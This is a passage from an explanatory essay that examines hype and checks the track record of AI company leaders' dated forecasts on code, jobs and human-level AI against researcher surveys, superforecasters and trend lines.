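Much of the exaggeration was therefore in the press releases before any journalist got involved. Exaggerating also seemed pointless, because exaggerated press releases were not clearly more likely to get into the news. But these are correlations, and press officers and journalists may independently exaggerate some findings in the same way.

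Rachel Adams and colleagues published a follow-up randomised trial in 2019. Nine press offices sent them 312 press releases before issuing them. The researchers suggested changes to a random selection, either matching the claims to the strength of the evidence or adding a sentence about whether the study could show cause and effect. The press offices often ignored the suggestions. When the researchers compared all the releases as assigned, 56% of news headlines matched the evidence in the group assigned corrected claims, against 52% in the other group. When they compared the releases by their final wording, the figures were 60% and 32%. The larger difference is less reliable because press offices chose which suggestions to accept. Neither comparison showed that more cautious releases received less news coverage.

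The trial suggests that AI leaders could state their uncertainty and still get into the news. But a reader can compare a press release about a drug with a published paper, whereas an AI leader's forecast about unemployment in 2030 usually has no paper to compare it with.

### A promise that doubters got wrong

In May 2020 Albert Bourla, the chief executive of Pfizer, said that if all went well his company could have a COVID-19 vaccine by the end of October. The fastest vaccine development until then, for mumps, had taken about four years. Rick Bright, who had run the American government agency that funds new vaccines, told Congress that even 12 to 18 months was optimistic. Ken Frazier, the head of Pfizer's rival Merck, said that people who promised a vaccine by the end of 2020 were doing the public "a grave disservice".

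Bourla's forecast was nearly right. On 9 November Pfizer and its partner BioNTech announced that their vaccine was more than 90% effective, and Britain authorised it on 2 December. Merck gave up on its own two vaccines in January. Bourla had a large financial stake in his forecast, but he also knew more than outsiders about how Pfizer's trial was going. Frazier was an industry insider too, so that status did not guarantee a good forecast.

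American officials acted without deciding whom to believe. In July 2020 they agreed to pay Pfizer $1.95 billion for 100 million doses, but only if regulators authorised the vaccine. If Bourla had been wrong, the government would have owed Pfizer nothing under that contract. Officials also backed several other companies.

The speed of COVID-19 vaccine development made many people suspicious. In Pew's polls, the share of Americans who would probably or definitely get vaccinated fell from 72% in May 2020 to 51% in September. In the September poll, 77% thought regulators were likely to approve a vaccine before fully knowing whether it was safe and effective. The share willing to get vaccinated rose to 60% in November, after vaccine companies began to report results.

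Keeping the promise didn't make the industry popular for long, either. Gallup found that 27% of Americans viewed the pharmaceutical industry positively in 2019, and 18% did in 2023. Drug prices and arguments over vaccine mandates probably mattered more to most people than whether Bourla had met the date he promised.

### Do failed promises destroy trust?

Brown and Michael's interviews show more limited damage from failed promises than their abstract describes. The abstract states that failed expectations have severely damaged the credibility of professions, institutions and industries, and scientists often warn that hype will destroy public trust when the promises fail. In the interviews, the head of a kidney patients' organisation said that patients no longer expected animal organs in the foreseeable future and thought stem cell research had overtaken that approach. A surgeon who had been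 through the same disappointment still expected stem cells to progress quickly, because he saw no reason to expect the same biological obstacles.

A biotechnology researcher was more sceptical and predicted that stem cells would run into "the same brick walls". Brown and Michael suggest that people close to the research are more ready to apply the lesson of one failure to the next technology. If so, the public may lose faith in one promise and then believe another, even from the same kind of speaker. But Brown and Michael interviewed only a few people and didn't measure trust before and after the disappointment.

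Nobody else seems to have measured well whether failed promises reduce trust. Zubin Master and David Resnik reviewed the question in 2013 and found that many scholars claimed hype reduces trust in science, but that little research had tested the claim. The polls on cars, genomes and drug companies can't settle the question, because none followed people who had heard a promise, believed it and then seen it fail.

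As the experiments on confident advisers suggest, a wrong forecast does a speaker little harm if people don't notice it. The deadline for a technology promise usually passes without an announcement, and the speaker may have made a new promise by then. Prospect adds that venture capitalists expect most of their investments to fail, so a wrong prediction rarely hurts them much. In *Hype not noise*, Pollock and Williams argue that hype has become more structured and governable since the dotcom boom of the 1990s. Investors may now hold company heads to account better than they used to, but this does little to help newspaper readers.

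The evidence that failed promises destroy trust in general is weak. It's more plausible that they damage trust in a particular technology among people who were following it closely. Visible harm, like the death in Arizona, seems to damage trust faster and among many more people.

### From earlier promoters to AI leaders

The financial incentives in AI are similar. Hendrix (2026) writes in *How to Study the Phenomenon of Tech Hype* that the trillions invested in AI both require hype and increase it. An AI leader's forecast can also become an obligation for others, as van Lente describes. This applies to promises about safety as well as capability, such as Altman's promise to match Anthropic's access for outside evaluators.

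But many AI capabilities have arrived quickly. Users can often test a claim about the next AI model within months, whereas some of Ford's engineers had left the company by the date it had promised to deliver. In July 2025, less than three years after ChatGPT came out, AI models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind solved enough problems for a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. People who assume that every bold claim about AI will fail, as the claims about the Segway did, would have been wrong to dismiss a prediction of that result.

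A quick success in the laboratory is a weaker guide to social effects. In October 2015 a blind man rode alone through Austin in one of Google's self-driving cars, but ten years later nearly all Americans still drove themselves. Forecasts about jobs and cures, like the promise of robotaxis, depend on more than the technology. AI could shorten some delays, for example by designing drugs faster, but patients would still have to take the drugs long enough to show whether they work.

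Unlike most earlier promoters, AI leaders predict harm as well as benefit, and some warn that their technology might kill everyone. The usual theory of hype, in which a promoter exaggerates the good and plays down the bad, therefore explains only some of what they say, unless the warnings also serve to advertise the product's power, as critics of "criti-hype" suspect.

A failed warning may also affect trust differently from a failed promise, because it is harder to recognise as a failure. People can still tire of false alarms. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter (2009) found that tornadoes killed more people in parts of the United States where earlier tornado warnings had more often been false. Expected deaths were 12–29% higher when the false alarm rate was one standard deviation higher. But residents learn within an hour whether a tornado warning was false, while no one can check a warning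 about superintelligence that has no date.

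## Have AI leaders forecast better than surveys and independent forecasters?

AI leaders have made some forecasts whose deadlines have passed, and these can be checked, unlike warnings with no date. Goldman thought an expert's track record might be the best evidence a layperson has, and it is especially useful when the expert has a stake. If three quarters of Altman's dated forecasts had come true, a listener wouldn't need to guess how much OpenAI's interests bias them, because any bias would already have lowered that share. If only a tenth had come true, the listener should discount his next forecast heavily, even if he had nothing to gain from it.

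### How to score a forecast

Amodei's forecast about AI-written code shows why a forecast's exact wording matters. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), he said on 10 March 2025 that AI was not far from writing 90% of the code, and that "I think we'll be there in three to six months". He added that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where AI writes essentially all of it. Fortune quoted the "may" in its article, but its photo caption had him saying that AI will be writing all code within a year.

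A fair scorer therefore starts with the exact words and the date, which here put the deadline for the 90% at 10 September 2025. The scorer also needs a test of success, which Amodei didn't give. He didn't specify whether he meant the code at Anthropic or all the code in the world, or whether a script that someone runs once and deletes should count. After checking the outcome, the scorer should look for a rival forecast from the same time, because a wrong forecast can still be closer than the others. Arvind Krishna, the chief executive of IBM, said that same week that the share would be more like 20–30%.

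Researchers often grade probability forecasts with the Brier score. For each forecast, they subtract 1 from the probability if the event happened or 0 if it didn't, and square the result. The score is the average of these squares, with 0 the best possible and 1 the worst. Suppose three out of four events happen. A forecaster who was 100% sure of all four scores 0 three times and 1 once, for an average of 0.25. That is no better than saying 50% every time, which also scores 0.25, and worse than saying 75% every time, which scores about 0.19.

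AI leaders seldom give the probabilities this calculation needs. Amodei gave one in the same interview as his code forecast. He was "maybe 70 or 80 percent" confident that within two to four years AI models would match Nobel Prize winners in many fields and do any job that people can do remotely. If that means 75%, he will score about 0.06 if it happens by March 2029 and 0.56 if it doesn't.

When predictions don't include probabilities, a scorer can only count how many came true. The State of AI Report, an annual review, publicly grades its own predictions, and it counts 33 of 69 as correct, 13 as partly correct and 23 as wrong. That is unusually open, but a 48% hit rate could be excellent or poor depending on how hard the predictions were.

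### Ten forecasts by company leaders

These ten forecasts include sceptical ones and some that came true. They are not a random sample, so the proportion that came true is weak evidence of overall accuracy.

| Speaker and date | Forecast | Deadline | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun, Meta, January 2022 | no model trained only on text will ever learn that an object on a table moves when the table does | none | wrong; chatbots could answer such questions by 2023 |
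| Elon Musk, xAI, April 2024 | AI will probably be smarter than any single human | around the end of 2025 | missed |
| Musk, November 2024 | human-level AI | 2026 | deadline still open |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI, January 2025 | AI agents "may" join the workforce and materially change companies' output | end of 2025 | partly right, mainly in programming |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic, March 2025 | AI writes 90% of the code | September 2025 | missed; about a year late at Anthropic, and about half across the industry in mid-2026 |
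| Amodei, March 2025 | AI "may" write essentially all of the code | March 2026 | had not happened |
| Arvind Krishna, IBM, March 2025 | AI writes 20–30% of the code, not 90% | none | about right for a year, then too low |
| Amodei, March 2025 | Anthropic's models "may" become able to help unskilled people make weapons such as viruses | end of 2025 | Anthropic added safeguards in May 2025 because it couldn't rule this out |
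| Amodei, May 2025 | half of entry-level white-collar jobs could go, with unemployment at 10–20% | May 2030 | deadline still open |
| Altman, June 2025 | AI systems will probably produce novel insights | end of 2026 | came true |

### Code at one company and code everywhere

In October 2025, a month after the deadline, the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research checked the code forecast in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* It interpreted the forecast generously, as one about Anthropic alone, and estimated that AI was writing about half of the code that Anthropic's engineers merged into its shared codebase. Some teams had reached 90%, and the company as a whole might have been close to that if throwaway scripts counted. Amodei had told an interviewer that the forecast was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, then said that it held on many teams but "not uniformly". The Information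 asked Claude, Anthropic's own chatbot, to grade the forecast, and Claude gave it an F.

Inside Anthropic, Amodei was right about the direction of the trend, but his forecast was about a year too early. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* puts Claude's share of merged code at over 80% in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The prospectus for Anthropic's share sale put the figure for September at over 90%, according to Montoro's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026), which also notes that the company didn't define what counts as a contribution. A prospectus is still better evidence than an interview, because a company can be sued over false statements in it.

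Amodei's forecast was much less accurate for the industry as a whole. DX's *AI-authored code has nearly doubled, but so has PR size* (2026) reports that developers at more than 400 companies put AI's share of code at 27.4% in the first quarter of 2026 and 51.9% in the second. JetBrains' *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026) reports a survey of over 15,000 developers, conducted between May and July, who said that agents wrote an average of about 47% of their code entirely. Only about 22% of them left more than 80% of their code to agents. These are developers' own estimates, and JetBrains' averages for the different ways of writing code add up to more than 100%. Even so, both results are closer to Krishna's range than to Amodei's 90%, though the DX figure was rising quickly.

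The share of code that AI writes also doesn't measure how much of the work it does. DX found that the typical batch of changes grew from 44 lines to 72 in a year, probably because AI writes more lines than people do for the same job. Anthropic says its engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but that this almost certainly overstates their productivity gain. Redwood Research guessed in 2025 that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of their code. In a March 2026 poll, the median member of Anthropic's research teams estimated a fourfold gain from its newest model, an estimate the company thought was somewhat too high.

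### Jobs, agents and human-level AI

The jobs forecast runs to May 2030, and the evidence so far is mixed. In August 2026 Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. The Banque de France found that French employers had cut permanent hiring of young people more in exposed occupations, but it found no clear fall in total headcount. Statistics Canada found that youth hiring had also dropped in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests other causes. The 19% gap compares two groups of workers, so it doesn't measure the share of entry-level jobs lost, and it is far below the half that was forecast.

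Intelligibberish's *AI Prediction Scorecard* (2026), on a website that tracks bold claims about AI, graded the previous year's forecasts early. It said in April 2026 that the agents "didn't show up" and the jobs "did disappear". But three months later, Anthropic's head of economics still saw no significant effect on the American labour market. Agents, meanwhile, were writing about half of the code in JetBrains' survey. Altman's forecast about agents at work looks partly right on this evidence, since they had begun to change the output of some software teams in 2025. They were rare elsewhere, and Gartner's figures show that most organisations still had none in 2026.

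Musk's forecast for 2025 had no clear test of success, because one person can be smarter than another in many ways. Inhumain's *AI Prediction Scorecard*, an anonymous tally, marks it wrong because no system was better than people across all kinds of thinking, a standard Musk could say he never promised to meet. However, Intelligibberish's *AI Predictions Six Months Later* (2026) lists him as expecting human-level AI by the end of 2026, and he would have had no reason to give a new date if he thought it had already arrived.

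Altman's forecast about novel insights was vague too, but AI has met it by any reasonable standard. Anthropic describes AI agents that worked on how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results in about a week, and the agents closed 97%. People chose the problem and how to score it, and the method didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models, but the agents designed every experiment themselves. AI has advanced at least as far in mathematics. In 2020 Christian Szegedy, then a researcher at Google, predicted that computers would beat people at proving theorems by 2030. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), an article on AI in mathematics, says that mathematicians took this for a joke and that the date now looks conservative.

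LeCun made the opposite mistake. Because he said "never", his forecast could be proved wrong at any time but could not be proved right. Altman's and Amodei's forecasts can't be proved wrong because they contain the word "may", and the same is true of the one about curing diseases, which uses "could".

### What researchers and forecasters expected

Surveys of AI researchers have often put milestones too late. In 2016 Katja Grace and colleagues asked 352 researchers when machines would outperform people at various tasks. Their combined forecast was 2024 for translating languages, which was about right, and 2026 for writing high-school essays. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that when AI Impacts surveyed researchers again in mid-2022, they still thought AI was years away from writing a high-school history essay, a few months before millions of people had ChatGPT. In the 2022 survey,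 the combined forecast for machines that are better than people at everything was 2060. A year later it was 2047. One year of progress can't account for a 13-year change, so at least one of those dates was badly wrong.

Professional forecasters missed some milestones by even more. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament with 169 people. Some were experts in AI, biology and other fields, and others were superforecasters, who had outstanding records in earlier tournaments. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares their forecasts with what happened.

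| AI result that occurred | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

On the olympiad, the superforecasters' 2.3% forecast has a Brier score of about 0.95 and the experts' 8.6% about 0.84, both close to the worst possible score of 1. A 50% forecast would have scored 0.25. The same people expected green hydrogen to be much cheaper than it turned out to be, so general pessimism about technology doesn't explain their low olympiad forecasts. But no AI leader seems to have published a probability in 2022 for olympiad gold, so this result doesn't show that Altman or Musk forecast better.

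Forecasters did better when they had a recent trend to extend. Epoch AI, a research group, reports on 421 volunteers who forecast AI progress in 2025, many of them early in AI careers. Their median forecast for a very hard mathematics test was 40%, and the best model scored 40.7%. They were slightly too high on a programming test and 20 points too low on a cybersecurity test. They did worse on revenue and public opinion. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined annual revenue of $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. They also expected about 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did. The revenue figure doesn't fit the argument sceptics often make that AI advances quickly on tests and slowly in the economy.

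The crowd on Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit forecasts, has one of the better records. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that the crowd's forecasts of AI test scores were among the best calibrated in a comparison that ended in 2023. Forecasts are well calibrated if events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Combining forecasts also helped in the 2022 tournament. Individual participants did no better than simple rules such as extending the current trend, but their median forecast was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's.

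### Leaders against the others

Only a few questions allow a direct comparison. Surveyed researchers clearly did better than Musk on whether human-level AI would arrive by the end of 2025. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, researchers gave machines a 10% chance of outperforming people at every task by 2027, so their figure for 2025 must have been lower. If Musk's "probably" meant 60%, his Brier score is 0.36 and theirs is 0.01 or less (lower is better), though their definition was stricter than his. A Redwood Research writer had expected Amodei's forecast about AI-written code to be wrong, and calculates having given the actual outcome more than twice the probability that Amodei's forecast implied.

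Amodei may have forecast dangerous capabilities better than the volunteers in Epoch AI's report. The volunteers gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' weapons risk from medium to high in 2025, and OpenAI did. In March of that year, Amodei said that Anthropic "may" reach a similar threshold of its own within months, and in May the company introduced the safeguards for that threshold. He had seen his company's test results, which the volunteers had not. But "may" could easily have meant a 30% chance too, and Anthropic itself decided when the threshold applied.

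AI leaders have tended to predict advances too early, and researchers and superforecasters too late. Anyone who ignored Amodei in 2025 and relied on surveys of researchers would have been poorly prepared for 2026, and anyone who planned around Musk's dates would also have been wrong. For the next year or two, the Metaculus crowd or a simple trend line looks like a better guide than either group. Hardly any long-range forecasts have come due, so their accuracy can't be compared yet. In March 2026 Intelligibberish contrasted Musk's date for human-level AI with the forecast of the Metaculus crowd, which gave it an even chance by 2033, and treated the gap as proof of hype, though it shows only that the two forecasts disagree.

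Even an excellent short-term record may be weak evidence that someone can forecast extinction. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found no significant link between people's accuracy on the first 38 questions to be settled and their estimates of the risk of catastrophe by 2100. The accurate forecasters disagreed about that risk as much as the inaccurate ones did. The tournament didn't include company heads as a group, but there is no obvious reason why a good forecast about code should make Amodei a better judge of the risk of extinction from AI.

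### Fame and accuracy

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent about two decades collecting more than 80,000 forecasts from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. He reported in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) that their forecasts were barely better than chance, and that simple extrapolation beat them. The experts whom journalists consulted most were more overconfident and less accurate than their obscure colleagues. Tetlock thought one reason was that people who explain everything with a single big idea tell better stories and sound surer, so they get on television. They also forecast worse than people who draw on many ideas and keep changing their minds.

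This evidence is about pundits, and AI leaders differ from them because they help build what they forecast, but some of it probably still applies. Suppose five equally well-informed company heads expect human-level AI in 2027, 2029, 2031, 2034 and 2038. If reporters put only the 2027 forecast in a headline, readers will see a date that is probably too early, even if the five are about right on average. Amodei also has one big idea, that models keep improving as companies use more computing power to train them. But forecasting from that idea means extending a trend, which is the simple method that beat Tetlock's experts. He may do better than most famous forecasters until the trend changes, and then do very badly.

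### Why the record is hard to read

When a claim is vague, the grader has to decide what was forecast. In September 2024 Altman wrote that superintelligence was possible in "a few thousand days". Inhumain records this as a forecast of human-level AI by about 2032, which replaces superintelligence with human-level AI and adds a date that Altman never gave. Zero Shot Press' *The Chorus of Warnings* grades Altman's forecast that AI will surpass people in every respect by 2030. It marked the forecast as 15% realised in February 2026, almost four years before the deadline.

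People also remember predictions selectively. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that he and his colleagues had predicted in 2019 that models would be earning billions of dollars and helping people write code within five years. That may well be true, but a listener can't tell which other predictions from 2019 he left out. Critics tend to select the failures. Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* lists 44 statements, six of them from Musk, but it leaves out his successes, so readers can't use it to work out how often he is right. Asking the same people the same question at regular intervals avoids both problems. The Forecasting Research Institute now does this with a panel of experts and superforecasters, who updated their forecasts in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). No AI company head is known to publish regular forecasts of this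 kind.

Some forecasts can't be scored because the measure they rely on is discontinued. The volunteers in Epoch AI's report had also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its rating of how dangerously persuasive its models were, but OpenAI dropped that category in April 2025.

Finally, a forecast can affect whether it comes true. Amodei runs Anthropic, so he could bring his code forecast closer by pressing engineers to use Claude for everything. Redwood Research suggested that staff may already have been using it this way partly to learn how the tool works. Managers elsewhere may also have pressed engineers to use AI, as DX lists such orders among the reasons for the jump in 2026. The jobs forecast could come true partly because employers who believe it stop hiring graduates before AI can do their work. It could also lead people to prevent the job losses, in which case scorers in 2030 would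 still count it as a miss.
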